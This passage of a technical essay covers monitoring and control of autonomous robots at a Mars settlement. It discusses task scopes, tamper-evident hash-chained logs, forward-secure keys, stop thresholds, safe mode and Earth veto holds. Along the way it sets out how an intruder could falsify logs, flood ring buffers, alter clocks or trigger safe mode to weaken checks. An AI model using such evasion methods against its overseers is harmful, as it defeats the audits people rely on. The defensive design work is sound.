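Operators can resolve part of this disagreement by setting each limit separately. A robot that meets boulders or frozen soil needs more space or energy, but it hardly ever needs a new password. Operators can therefore strictly limit which systems it may contact without hindering its work much, and give it a generous energy budget. The permitted area is harder to set, because the same extra 50 metres that lets a digger avoid bad ground could bring it close to the crew.

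A trial on Earth could measure the trade-off by having one digger do the same job under a tight, a medium and a loose scope. Researchers would choose each day's scope at random so that weather and wear affected all three equally. Operators would answer the digger's requests only once a day. If daily output typically varied by 20 per cent, about 63 days on each scope would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference between any two scopes.

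Staff would also stage 30 harmful actions under each scope, including some like the ramp and the password. Auditors would try to find them using only the scope and the digger's records. If the auditors found all 30, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that auditors would find at least 90 per cent of similar actions. Researchers would have to repeat the trial for each type of planner, because a planner that only rearranges requested activities makes different mistakes from a general AI model.

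If the medium scope produced nearly as much soil as the loose one and the auditors still found almost all the staged actions, the settlement would have little reason to use the loose scope. If output rose substantially only under the loose scope, the settlement would have to choose between more water and better audits. It could reduce this tradeoff by letting two residents widen a scope for a few hours when the digger hit something unexpected.

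## Can the logs of a compromised robot be trusted?

To find out whether a digger stayed within its scope, auditors need a record of what it did, and the digger writes most of that record itself. If an intruder controls the digger, its log may be false. Cryptography can protect the entries the digger wrote before the intrusion, but auditors need evidence from other machines to establish what happened afterwards.

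### What a robot should record

A useful log lets an investigator follow an action from the order to its result. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted an open standard for such logs. Their "ethical black box" is the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, an idea that Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had argued for in 2017. They designed it for robots that interact with people, but most of it would suit a hauler:

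| What to record | Example from the hauler | In the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Order and issuer | 5,025, drive to fuel store, planner's key | Text of the order optional, no field for its sender |
| Software version | Drive software 4.2 | Robot's version number, optional |
| Time | 23:11:40 | Recorder's time and robot's time, both required |
| Sensor inputs | Rock 2 metres ahead | Optional |
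| Action chosen | Turn left to avoid rock | Decision and reason, optional |
| Result | Wheel speed requested 0.50 m/s, measured 0.31 | Requested and actual values, optional |

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's work. If the recorder is separate hardware, a compromised robot can send it false data but should not be able to erase existing records. The draft also allows the recorder to be a software module inside the robot's own controller, where an intruder could reach it.

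The draft is better suited to investigating accidents than attacks. Each record ends with a checksum, a short number that reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the record can calculate a matching checksum. The recorded reason for a decision may also be incomplete, as an AI model's written reasoning can be.

A full record would be far too large to send home. Winfield and colleagues suggest recording motor and sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image about every ten seconds. At 307,200 bytes per image, the size in their example, one robot would produce about 2.7 gigabytes of images a day, more than 130 times the hauler's share of the relay network.

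### Rules and standards since 2025

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require some of these records from 20 January 2027. Van der Zwaan (2026), of Solid Sands, warns that some manufacturers underestimate the changes they need to make by then. The regulation (EUR-Lex) requires machines to collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in their software. Manufacturers must enable a log of such interventions and of new safety software for five years after each upload. For machines that learn and work with some autonomy, the control system must also retain data on safety decisions for a year and keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", which resembles a task scope.

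The regulation allows both sets of records to be used only to show an authority that the machine complies with the rules. A settlement would need its own rules for using the records to find an intruder.

On 2 December 2026, China proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on data recording. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) says another would give every robot a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace who was responsible for an incident. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, had reached its final draft by June. Its European counterpart was at an earlier stage. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, explains that the European draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as sensor values, from changes in its users or surroundings.

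A robot could keep every record these rules require and still let an intruder rewrite them.

### How a hash chain reveals an altered entry

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same value. In a hash chain, the robot calculates each entry's value from the entry itself and the value before it:

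hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the hash function and hᵢ is the value stored with entry number i. To illustrate, a simpler function could multiply the previous value by 7, add the metres driven and keep the last three digits. If the starting value is 0 and the hauler drives 900 metres to the plant, unloads, drives 850 metres to the fuel store and parks, the four stored values are 900, 300, 950 and 650.

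An intruder then changes the third entry to say that the hauler stayed at the plant. An auditor recalculates each value from the entry and the stored value before it:

| Entry | Metres driven | Stored value | Recalculated value | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to plant | 900 | 900 | 900 | Yes |
| 2. Unload | 0 | 300 | 300 | Yes |
| 3. Stay at plant (altered) | 0 | 950 | 100 | No |
| 4. Park | 0 | 650 | 650 | Yes |

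The check fails at entry 3. If the intruder replaces 950 with 100, the check fails at entry 4, because 7 × 100 gives 700, not 650. If the intruder also replaces 650 with 700, the whole chain is consistent again. The change is then detectable only if someone else has a copy of the original final value.

In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) tested a hash-chained log on 103 simulated runs of a Unitree humanoid. Li made four damaged copies of each run's log: one with a record altered, one with a record deleted from the middle, one with two records swapped and one with a record duplicated. The software detected all 412 cases, and the chained log took up 1.72 per cent more storage than a plain log. A program that checked only the plain log's format had no means of detecting the damage and detected none. Li did not test deletion of the last records or replacement of the whole log, and acknowledges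 that software can't detect either from the chain without an outside reference.

Li's prototype is also slow. It rechecks the whole chain before adding each entry, so writing 500 entries took 52 seconds on a fast computer. Engineers could avoid the rechecking by having the robot store the last value it checked.

The check also fails if radiation flips a bit in an entry. If the hauler keeps a second copy in separate memory, auditors can usually recover the original entry and see what changed.

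### Keys that the robot erases

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a way to protect earlier entries even if nobody has received a recent copy. For the hauler, it would work like this:

1. Before launch, engineers give the hauler a secret key, A₁, and keep a copy on Earth.
2. The hauler writes its first entry and uses A₁ to calculate an authentication code for the entry's chain value.
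3. It puts A₁ through a hash function to produce the next key, A₂, and erases A₁.
4. It repeats these steps with a new key for every entry.

Auditors on Earth can calculate all the keys from A₁. An intruder who takes over after the fourth entry finds only A₅. Hash functions can't be run backwards, so the intruder can't recover A₃ and make a valid code for an altered third entry. This protection depends on the hauler actually erasing each key, and some memory chips keep old copies of data that software has overwritten.

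The intruder can still delete the last two entries, so the log appears to end when the hauler unloaded. If the log continues, the next entry will expose the gap, because the intruder doesn't have the third and fourth keys. If it stops there, auditors may think the hauler lost power. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a similar attack on logs that have one code for everything written so far. If the system also stores earlier codes unencrypted, an attacker can delete recent entries and put back an older code that matches what is left. Their system, Nitro, encrypts the stored codes to prevent this.

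A logging system must also record events as fast as the robot generates them. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, other logging systems lost between 31 and 98 per cent of their entries, while Nitro lost almost none. The tests ran on a machine with 36 logical processor cores, so Nitro might lose more entries on a hauler's small computer.

### Checking one entry with a hash tree

With a plain hash chain, an auditor checking one old entry may need every entry after it. A hash tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the hauler's four entries, the first two hashes give one value and the last two give another. Combining those two values gives the root, the single value at the top of the tree.

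To prove that entry 3, the drive to the fuel store, is in the log, the hauler sends the entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined value for entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then combines that with the value for entries 1 and 2. If the result equals the root that Earth already holds, the entry is genuine.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one value to the proof. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach report that a proof for one event among 80 million took 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their design also lets an operator delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that nothing else is missing. A settlement could use this to delete private recordings.

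### Entries that were false from the start

None of these methods ensures that a new entry is true. An intruder who controls the hauler can drive it to the fuel store, log it as "parked at plant" and add a valid code with the current key, leaving the chain intact. If someone altered the software before launch, the whole log may be unreliable.

Schneier and Kelsey accept this limit and add that a careful attacker could create log entries for a fake attack hours after the real one. Investigators who believed the fake attack was the start of the intrusion would trust the entries before it, including those the attacker had written since the real attack. Auditors therefore can't rely on the log alone to establish when an intrusion began.

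### Flooded logs, missing intervals and altered clocks

Many machines, including the ethical black box, store their log in a ring, in which the newest entry replaces the oldest when memory is full. SPARTA's *Overflow Audit Log* (DE-0010, 2023) describes an attacker who fills the ring with harmless events to overwrite the incriminating ones before the spacecraft can send them to Earth.

Suppose the hauler's ring holds 10,000 entries and normally gains one every ten seconds, so each entry lasts almost 28 hours. The hauler reaches the fuel store at 23:40, and the intruder starts asking it for a status report every second. The 23:40 entry disappears by 02:27, three minutes before the relay pass.

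Engineers can record orders that move the robot or change its software in separate memory that status reports can't overwrite. The hauler can also store 10,000 identical requests as one entry with a count. SPARTA's *Unexpected Audit Log Rotation* recommends an alarm when a log starts over at an unexpected time. Another SPARTA countermeasure requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

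Missing intervals can be harder to notice. SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) describes attackers who remove commands from a spacecraft's history and insert harmless ones so that the totals still agree. Numbering the entries and erasing old keys makes this tampering detectable in records from before the intrusion. The hauler should also write an entry every minute when it is idle, because otherwise a deleted hour looks the same as an hour in which nothing happened. A flat battery or a restart can also leave a gap, so a separate counter should record every restart.

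An attacker can also change the clock. If the hauler's clock is 13 and a half hours slow, a drive that begins at 23:11 is logged as beginning at 09:41, during the working day. The hash chain would expose this change because the drive comes after an entry marked 10:05. If the clock ran only a few minutes slow, the entries would still be in order and the chain would not reveal the change.

For such attacks, SPARTA recommends alternative time sources and a time system that keeps working when the main source fails. The hauler could compare its clock with the base station's and keep a separate count of seconds that no command can reset. The ethical black box records its own time alongside the robot's, so a difference between them is visible.

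### Auditing over a narrow link

In Li's longest test, each log entry took up about 634 bytes. At that size, 200 robots each writing an entry every ten seconds would produce 1.1 gigabytes a day, almost three times what the Mars relay network returned daily in spring 2026.

Instead, each robot can send a short summary every hour, consisting of the latest value in its hash chain:

32 bytes × 200 robots × 24 hours = 153,600 bytes, or about 154 kB a day

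Even a direct link to Earth at 500 bits per second could carry that in 41 minutes. In *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*, Kelsey and Schneier (1999) worked on ways to verify logs over slow connections.

The summary commits the robot to one version of events, though it doesn't show what the robot did. Suppose auditors request the hauler's log from 23:00 to midnight at the next uplink, and about 228 kilobytes of entries return on a later pass. The auditors recalculate the chain and compare the result with the summary from midnight. An intruder who sees the request can refuse to answer, but can't produce a different log that matches the summary.

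Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody can detect tampering in a log that is never examined. Auditors should therefore request logs from some randomly chosen hours as well as from the suspicious ones. A random 5 per cent of the fleet's hours would amount to 55 megabytes of logs a day. If an intruder left contradictory entries in ten separate hours, the auditors would have a 40 per cent chance of receiving at least one of them.

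SPARTA warns that an attacker may switch a spacecraft to reduced or summary telemetry so that everything looks routine. Operators on Earth, not the robot, should therefore choose which hours to inspect, and each robot should keep its full log until they confirm receipt. Two weeks of entries during a conjunction would take up about 77 megabytes per robot, which is easy to store.

### Countersigned summaries

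An intruder could wipe the hauler's memory before the next relay pass, destroying any summary stored only there. To protect the summary, the hauler can also send it to the base station over the local radio. The base station adds the time, signs the summary and stores it, then returns a signed receipt for the hauler's log. At the next pass, the base station sends its copies to Earth.

This also helps with altered clocks. If the base station received one summary at 23:00 and another at midnight, the hauler must have written every entry between them during that hour, whatever time its own clock showed.

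The interval between summaries determines how much recent history an intruder could remove without immediate detection. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests storing a signed value elsewhere after every privileged action when the risk is high. The hauler might therefore send an extra summary before a software update or a drive outside its normal route.

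The base station could be compromised too. It might show residents one version of a log and Earth another, so Crosby and Wallach advise auditors to compare the values they receive. Robots can also exchange their latest chain values and record them in their own logs, a method Schneier and Kelsey describe. If an inspection robot and two other haulers have each stored hauler 7's value from 23:00, an intruder would have to alter all three of their logs to hide a change to hauler 7's earlier entries.

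Some of these witnesses should belong to different organisations. *Agent Flight Recorder (2026)*, which proposes tamper-evident records for AI agents, criticises a cloud logging service for requiring users to trust its operator, who may be a party to the dispute. Similarly, a company's base station should not hold the only copies of its haulers' logs, in case the haulers damage someone else's equipment.

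A countersignature proves that a summary existed at a certain time. It doesn't prove that the entries behind it were true.

### What the charger recorded

Physical evidence can expose a log that was false when it was written. Suppose an inspection robot's log shows that it stood idle for six hours overnight. The robot uses 60 watts when idle, so it should have used 360 watt-hours. But in the morning the charger had to supply 1,150 watt-hours to return the battery to the previous evening's level.

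The missing 790 watt-hours would be enough for about 4.2 hours of driving, since the robot uses 250 watts when driving, 190 more than when idle. At 0.5 metres per second, it could have travelled 7.5 kilometres in that time.

The charger has its own meter and log, so an intruder who controlled only the robot could not change the reading. The robot could avoid the charger by taking energy from somewhere else, but that would leave a shortage there.

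Innocent causes could together explain nearly all of the discrepancy. A worn battery wastes more energy while charging, a heater may have run through a cold night, the meter may be faulty, or a resident may have used the battery to power a tool. For example, a 100-watt heater running for six hours would use 600 watt-hours. If the battery also lost 15 per cent of the energy supplied to it, the charger would have to provide (360 + 600) / 0.85, or about 1,129 watt-hours, without the robot moving at all.

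To find out, residents could park the robot in front of a camera for six hours on an equally cold night and measure the charge again. If it needed about 1,150 watt-hours to recharge, the first reading would no longer be suspicious. If it needed 500, they should look for wheel tracks. Older charger records would also help, because a battery usually wears out gradually over months.

Short drives could still go unnoticed. A 15-minute drive uses about 48 watt-hours more than standing idle, so it would be hard to detect if the charge normally varied by 50 watt-hours from night to night.

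### A test of the whole scheme

The year-long desert trial suggested for behavioural baselines could also test these safeguards. The team staging the misuses would take over some of the robots and try to hide what it did. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses (2026)* lists attacks on software logs that the team could use, including removing, altering and reordering records, substituting evidence, cutting off the end of the log and rebuilding the whole chain. The team would also flood the logs, alter clocks and write entries that were false from the start. Other robots would have only harmless problems, such as flipped bits, restarts, cold nights and worn batteries.

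The auditors would receive hourly summaries, countersigned copies and charger readings, and could request full logs only within a daily data limit.

Auditors should detect every change the team makes to an entry protected by an erased key or an outside summary, provided they requested that part of the log. Even one miss would point to a mistake in the design or the software. Detection is not guaranteed for entries that were false from the start, so the team should stage secret drives of 5, 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes to find the shortest that auditors can reliably detect. The organisers should also count how many untouched robots the auditors wrongly suspect.

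For each compromised robot, the auditors should have to estimate when the intrusion began. If their estimate were two hours too late, they would treat two hours of the intruder's entries as reliable evidence.

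## When should a robot be stopped before Earth can reply?

An accurate log helps investigators afterwards but doesn't stop a robot. Earth's first order took 4 hours 14 minutes to reach the runaway hauler, long enough for serious damage. A robot that stops itself on suspicion avoids much of that damage, but if the suspicion is wrong, the settlement loses work it may need to survive.

Bailey and Tinney argue that a spacecraft must be able to block malicious commands or switch to a safe configuration without waiting for Earth. Sometimes even the colony's residents would be too slow to intervene. With the surgical robot RAVEN II, for example, there would have been less than a tenth of a second's warning.

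Operators of industrial machinery are more cautious. Le and Stadler (2026) note in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* that security guidelines for industrial control systems leave the response largely to people. A stop can also affect other machines. In December 2016, the orbiter Mars Odyssey put itself on standby because of uncertainty about its orientation, interrupting its relay service for the rovers (Design World, *Orbiter Recovering From Precautionary Pause In Activity*, 2016).

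### A rule for stopping

Let p be the probability of misuse, meaning any unauthorised activity. C is the cost of a needless stop, and L is the loss from waiting for Earth while misuse continues. On average, stopping is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

C and L need only share a unit, such as hours of work lost across the settlement. If C is 10 and L is 200 for a hauler, the threshold is 10 / 210, or about 5 per cent. For a robot that maintains the crew's oxygen supply, C might be 500, which raises the threshold to about 71 per cent with L still at 200.

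A 5 per cent threshold means accepting many needless stops. At exactly that probability, there are 19 needless stops for every justified one, and together they lose as much as the justified stop saves.

The rule depends on the probability of misuse, not on how unusual the behaviour looks. In the earlier example of 200 robots, there were about 3,000 false alarms for each real misuse, so the probability of misuse after one alarm was 0.03 per cent. To justify stopping a hauler, the monitor would need further evidence that is about 150 times more common in misuse than in false alarms. For the oxygen robot, the evidence would have to be 7,500 times more common.

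The threshold also depends on the delay. If damage builds up steadily, an always-open link that cut the response interval from 254 minutes to 73 would reduce L from 200 to about 57 and raise the hauler's threshold to 15 per cent. The delay affects C too, because a hauler that only Earth can restart stays parked until Earth replies. C is much lower if residents can inspect and restart the hauler in ten minutes.

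Le and Stadler tested a similar rule in a simulation of an industrial network that controls two water tanks. Their simple strategy resets a machine when the expected harm exceeds a threshold based on the cost of a reset. A trained strategy that also considered later steps had lower total costs against all three types of attacker. In the simulation, every response takes effect immediately, and the paper leaves operational safety for future work, so neither strategy is ready for a hauler on Mars.

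### Graded responses

The rule assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss and, if the misuse is real, causes no loss of its own. Both assumptions can be false. Stopping the oxygen robot interrupts the air supply whether or not an intruder controls the robot. If the interruption causes a loss of 500 and the stop prevents a loss of only 200, the robot should never stop. A stop can also create a new danger, for instance if a loaded hauler with weak brakes stops on the ramp.

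The rule also offers only two choices, stopping or waiting. Bailey and Tinney list six responses, from logging to recovery. The settlement might apply them like this:

| Response | Hauler | Digger | Oxygen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Commands and route | Also contacts with other systems | Also valve settings |
| Alert | Unplanned trip | Contact outside its task scope | Any unapproved change |
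| Collect evidence | Camera image, copy of memory | Also its plan | Independent air measurement |
| Restrict | Half speed, approved tracks only | No orders to other robots | Keep current safe settings |
| Isolate | Cut motor power and most radio links | Same, with bucket lowered | Only after a backup takes over |
| Recover | Trusted software, then test drives | Same, then a narrow task scope | Reload while the backup works |

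Logging and alerts cost little, so they can start on very weak evidence. Restrictions cost more but can still prevent much of the damage. Suppose a restriction prevents 150 of the 200 units of loss, and a needless one costs 2 for the hauler, 5 for the digger and 20 for the oxygen robot. A needless stop costs 10, 30 and 500:

| Robot | Stop, if there is no other option | Restrict | Stop, if restriction is possible |
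|---|---|---|---|
| Hauler | 5% | 1.3% | 14% |
| Digger | 13% | 3% | 33% |
| Oxygen robot | 71% | 12% | 91% |

The last column compares a stop with a restriction. For the hauler, stopping it instead of restricting it adds 8 to the losses and prevents an extra 50, so the threshold is 8 / 58. A monitor that can restrict the robot can therefore act earlier and stop it less often.

In *RobResilience*, Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026) programmed a simulated two-armed robot to continue, repair itself or halt during an attack. The software checks whether the task needs the affected part, estimates how well the robot can still perform, and looks for a repair. In one scenario, an attack disabled both arms while the robot was driving. Its estimated performance stayed at 93 per cent and it finished the task. When the researchers assumed that losing an arm did more harm, the estimate fell to 67 per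 cent, below the 72 per cent minimum, and the robot halted. If it could restore one arm, the estimate rose to 81 per cent and the robot carried on.

The team set the detection thresholds to zero in all eight scenarios, so the software recognised every attack. The results show how a robot can choose between responses, but not how much suspicion should trigger one.

### Safe mode

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) places automatic entry into safe mode, a protective state in which a machine stops work and waits for instructions, at the lowest level, Level 0. A spacecraft must reach Level 3 before it may carry out its own plans for handling faults without approval from the ground.

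A robot can enter safe mode in stages. Craig and colleagues explain that the Carruthers observatory first turns towards the Sun and rolls slowly, then enters safe mode and switches off its instruments only if necessary. A hauler could first brake, then switch off everything except its heaters, radio and monitor. Wang notes that a spacecraft in orbit usually keeps its essential functions running until people on the ground can verify the situation. The oxygen robot's essential function is supplying air, so it has to keep doing that in safe mode.

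Safe mode can also fail. In February 2026 one of the two spacecraft in ESA's Proba-3 mission lost its orientation, and the same problem prevented it from entering safe mode, according to ESA's *Work ongoing to restore contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026). Its solar panel turned away from the Sun, the battery ran down and ESA lost contact for a month. A hauler's emergency brake should therefore work even if the main computer fails.

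### Timers that act when commands stop arriving

A command-loss timer measures how long a machine has gone without a valid command. If that time passes a set limit, the machine tries to restore contact, perhaps by restarting its computer or switching to another antenna. CAPSTONE, a small NASA spacecraft near the Moon, stopped receiving commands on 26 January 2023 but kept sending telemetry. Its timer restarted the spacecraft 11 days later, which restored the link (NASA, *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue*, 2023).

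Waiting for an automatic reset can be too slow. ESA's Jupiter probe Juice lost contact with Earth in July 2025, six weeks before a flyby of Venus, and its next reset was 14 days away. According to ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* (2025), engineers sent commands without knowing whether the probe could receive them. The recovery took almost 20 hours, although each signal took only 11 minutes to arrive. The cause was a software bug that had left the signal amplifier switched off.

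Voyager 2 had a similar fallback. On 21 July 2023, commands from NASA accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft was due to correct its orientation automatically in October, and NASA also planned to "shout" a command at it with a powerful antenna. Data began to return on 4 August, according to NASA (2023). The commands came from the legitimate operators, so authenticating them would not have prevented the problem.

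A hauler could use two timers. The first would stop a moving hauler after, say, 30 seconds without a signed signal from the settlement's base station. The second would restart its communications after a long silence from Earth. If the second timer were set to 24 hours, it would run out repeatedly during a two-week conjunction, so operators would have to lengthen it beforehand.

Neither timer detects an intruder who has a valid key, because the intruder's commands reset the count. The hauler could keep a separate timer for messages from auditors on Earth, who would sign them with a different key than the one the control room uses.

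### How an intruder could exploit automatic stops

An intruder who knows what makes a hauler stop can cause a stop without being able to send the hauler commands. Jamming the base station's signal for 30 seconds would halt every moving hauler. False position data could make one appear to be inside the fuel store. The Aerospace Corporation's *Using fault management system against you* warns that attackers look for alarm thresholds and recovery procedures, and may combine several harmless-looking events to trigger safe mode when they choose.

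An attacker may cause a stop to exploit the weaker protections that follow it. On many spacecraft, safe mode accepts a wider range of commands, relaxes checks on their age or resets counters to make recovery easier, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Exploit Reduced Protections During Safe-Mode* (2022). If a hauler reset its command counter to zero, it would accept recordings of old commands that were still within the time limit. The Aerospace Corporation recommends a "cyber-safe mode" that keeps authentication and encryption on and runs software from protected memory. It also recommends that designers check whether an attacker could trigger each automatic response and benefit from the result.

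Limiting the number of stops can reduce the damage from false alarms. The settlement might let monitors stop no more than three of the twelve haulers at once on suspicion alone, so false alarms could stop at most a quarter of soil deliveries. A further stop would need a resident's approval. But an intruder could use up the limit with three false alarms and then misuse a fourth hauler. Stops for clear dangers, such as a hauler driving towards a person, should therefore not count towards the limit.

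Backup robots make stops less harmful. If a spare could take over the oxygen robot's work within minutes, C might fall from 500 to 50, and the threshold for stopping would drop from 71 to 20 per cent. The Aerospace Corporation's *Not being able to recover from cyberattack* similarly recommends spare satellites and varied designs, which give an attacker more targets to defeat. An identical spare would help if a motor broke, but it might share the original robot's software flaws.

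Regular restarts can limit an undetected intrusion. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) studies a controller that reinitialises at fixed intervals, even if its detector has missed an attack. Haulers are parked at night, so they could reload trusted software then with little disruption to their work. This would remove malicious code from working memory, but an intruder with a stolen key could regain access the next morning.

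### Holding a command so that Earth can veto it

Stopping a hauler is reversible, but venting a fuel tank or erasing the only backup software is not. The Aerospace Corporation wants two separate authentications for any command with unrecoverable consequences. A settlement could also require the robot to report the command to Earth and wait before carrying it out. The auditors who can veto the command should have their own computers and keys, because it may have come from a compromised control room.

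The hold has to be longer than the whole response interval. Suppose a command to vent a tank arrives at midnight, when Mars is 14 light-minutes from Earth. A 30-minute hold would cover the signal's round trip, but the robot would vent the tank at 00:30, two hours before the first relay pass. With the relay times in the hauler example, a veto would arrive at 04:14, so a five-hour hold would leave 46 minutes to spare.

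A normal delay could be much longer. If the analysts missed the 04:00 uplink and the next chance came one Martian day later, their veto would arrive almost 29 hours after the command. Operators might therefore choose a delay of 36 hours, or longer before a conjunction. The delay has little effect on planned work, because the control room can send the command two days early.

An intruder could also block the relay and wait for the hold to expire. To prevent this, the robot could require explicit approval from Earth, so that the tank would stay closed if no reply came. But then no irreversible command could go ahead during a communications blackout unless people at the settlement had authority to approve it.

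Emergencies need such an exception. If a fire started beside the tank, venting the fuel at once might prevent an explosion. The robot could accept an order from two residents who each turned a physical key at the site, in line with the earlier rule that the crew must authorise dangerous actions. An intruder might fake a fire alarm to get them to give that order, so they should first check a camera or a separate heat sensor. The hold should never apply to orders to stop.

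### One incident from alert to recovery

At 23:11 the hauler accepts command 5,025, the order to drive to the fuel store. This time a separate monitor can limit power to the hauler's motors. The monitor finds no matching entry in the plan and estimates a 6 per cent probability of misuse, which is enough to restrict the hauler but not to stop it. The monitor halves the hauler's speed to 0.25 metres per second, blocks entry to the fuel store and alerts the residents.

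Eight minutes later, a resident confirms that nobody at the settlement requested the trip. The estimate rises above 14 per cent, and the monitor cuts power to the motors. The hauler has travelled about 120 metres of the 850-metre route.

Nobody restarts the hauler yet, because a restart could erase evidence. The monitor copies the hauler's memory and log to separate storage, and the base station signs the latest value in the log's hash chain. A resident photographs the wheel tracks and notes who used the maintenance equipment that evening.

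The relay pass at 02:30 carries the alerts and the day's command records, and the full memory copy follows over the next two weeks. The Aerospace Corporation's *Not knowing that you were attacked, or attack was attempted* calls for sending such records to Earth within a set time so that analysts can combine them with records from the ground. By 03:29 the analysts have found that command 5,025 is in neither the control-room log nor the ground station's recording, so someone outside the control room probably has the hauler's key.

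Earth's reply arrives at 04:14 with a command for the hauler to reject its old key. Each robot has a different key, but the intruder may have copied all the keys in the control room. Until the analysts rule that out, the other haulers work only in daylight and on approved tracks.

To send the hauler a new key, the control room encrypts it with a separate key that it reserves for replacements and that the hauler keeps in a protected chip. The old key isn't safe for this, because an intruder who recorded the message could decrypt it. If the separate key may also have leaked, a resident installs the new key by cable. Either way, the hauler must be running trusted software first, because a malicious program could steal the new key as soon as it arrived.

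The trusted copy is stored in memory that ordinary commands cannot change. The hauler checks the copy's digital signature and restarts from it. An old copy may still contain the flaw that let the intruder in, so engineers install any missing security updates before reconnecting the hauler to other robots. A sample requirement from the Aerospace Corporation allows 20 minutes to return from cyber-safe mode to normal operations. This limit covers only the restart after the threat is over, and finding the cause may take weeks.

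The hauler then returns to work in stages. It first drives an empty test lap while a resident holds a stop button, and then hauls soil at half speed for three days. If all 27 trips go well, the operators can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in ten trips would go wrong, so extra checks continue after it returns to full speed. This staged approach is common in spaceflight. ESA's *Proba-3's Coronagraph is alive!* (2026) describes a team running health checks in safe mode after regaining contact, and Mars Odyssey's operators planned to resume its relay service a week before its own scientific work.

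Finally, engineers revise the behavioural baseline. They remove all data from the estimated start of the intrusion onward, which may be well before 23:11. They assign the slow trips during recovery to a separate operating mode so that half speed doesn't become part of the baseline for normal trips. If the investigation shows that the order came from a maintenance tablet, they add a rule to the monitor for commands from that source.

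### Exercises that could set the thresholds

Attack exercises on real spacecraft have begun, but the published results include little about how quickly defenders detect an intrusion or recover from it. *Europe hosts first in-orbit satellite cybersecurity competition* (Jenkins, 2025) describes a contest that used three orbiting satellites. Of the 559 teams that entered the qualifying rounds, five reached the final. Participants submitted 660 correct flags, the codes that prove a team has solved a challenge. These figures measure only the attackers' success.

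Simulations measure responses more directly. Le and Stadler tested each trained strategy in 20 runs against each type of attacker, and their best one performed nearly as well as a strategy that could see everything the attacker did. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) also optimised automatic responses on a digital twin, but it covered office-type computer systems and left machines such as robots for future work.

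Researchers would have to measure C, L and p on working robots to set thresholds for a settlement, and the desert trial suggested earlier could do this. Organisers would measure C by stopping haulers and diggers at random times when no misuse was happening and recording the lost work, including the time to restart. They would measure L by staging misuse around dummy fuel tanks and letting it continue for 15, 73 or 254 minutes before an order arrived. They would get the figures for the oxygen robot from a duplicate air system that nobody depended on.

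Checking p, the monitor's estimate of the probability of misuse, would take the most data. If the estimates are accurate, about one in 20 alarms with an estimate of 5 per cent should be real. The organisers would need about 460 such alarms to confirm that rate to within two percentage points. They would have to stage far more misuse than a settlement would normally see, so they should adjust the results for how often misuse really occurs.

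The organisers could then randomly assign each day to one of three policies: wait for Earth, stop automatically or use graded responses. A separate team would try to trigger needless stops and exploit safe mode. The settlement should adopt graded responses if they prevented nearly as much damage as automatic stops and lost much less work. If the team could repeatedly halt the fleet, the designers would need to fix the triggers before giving monitors the authority to stop robots.
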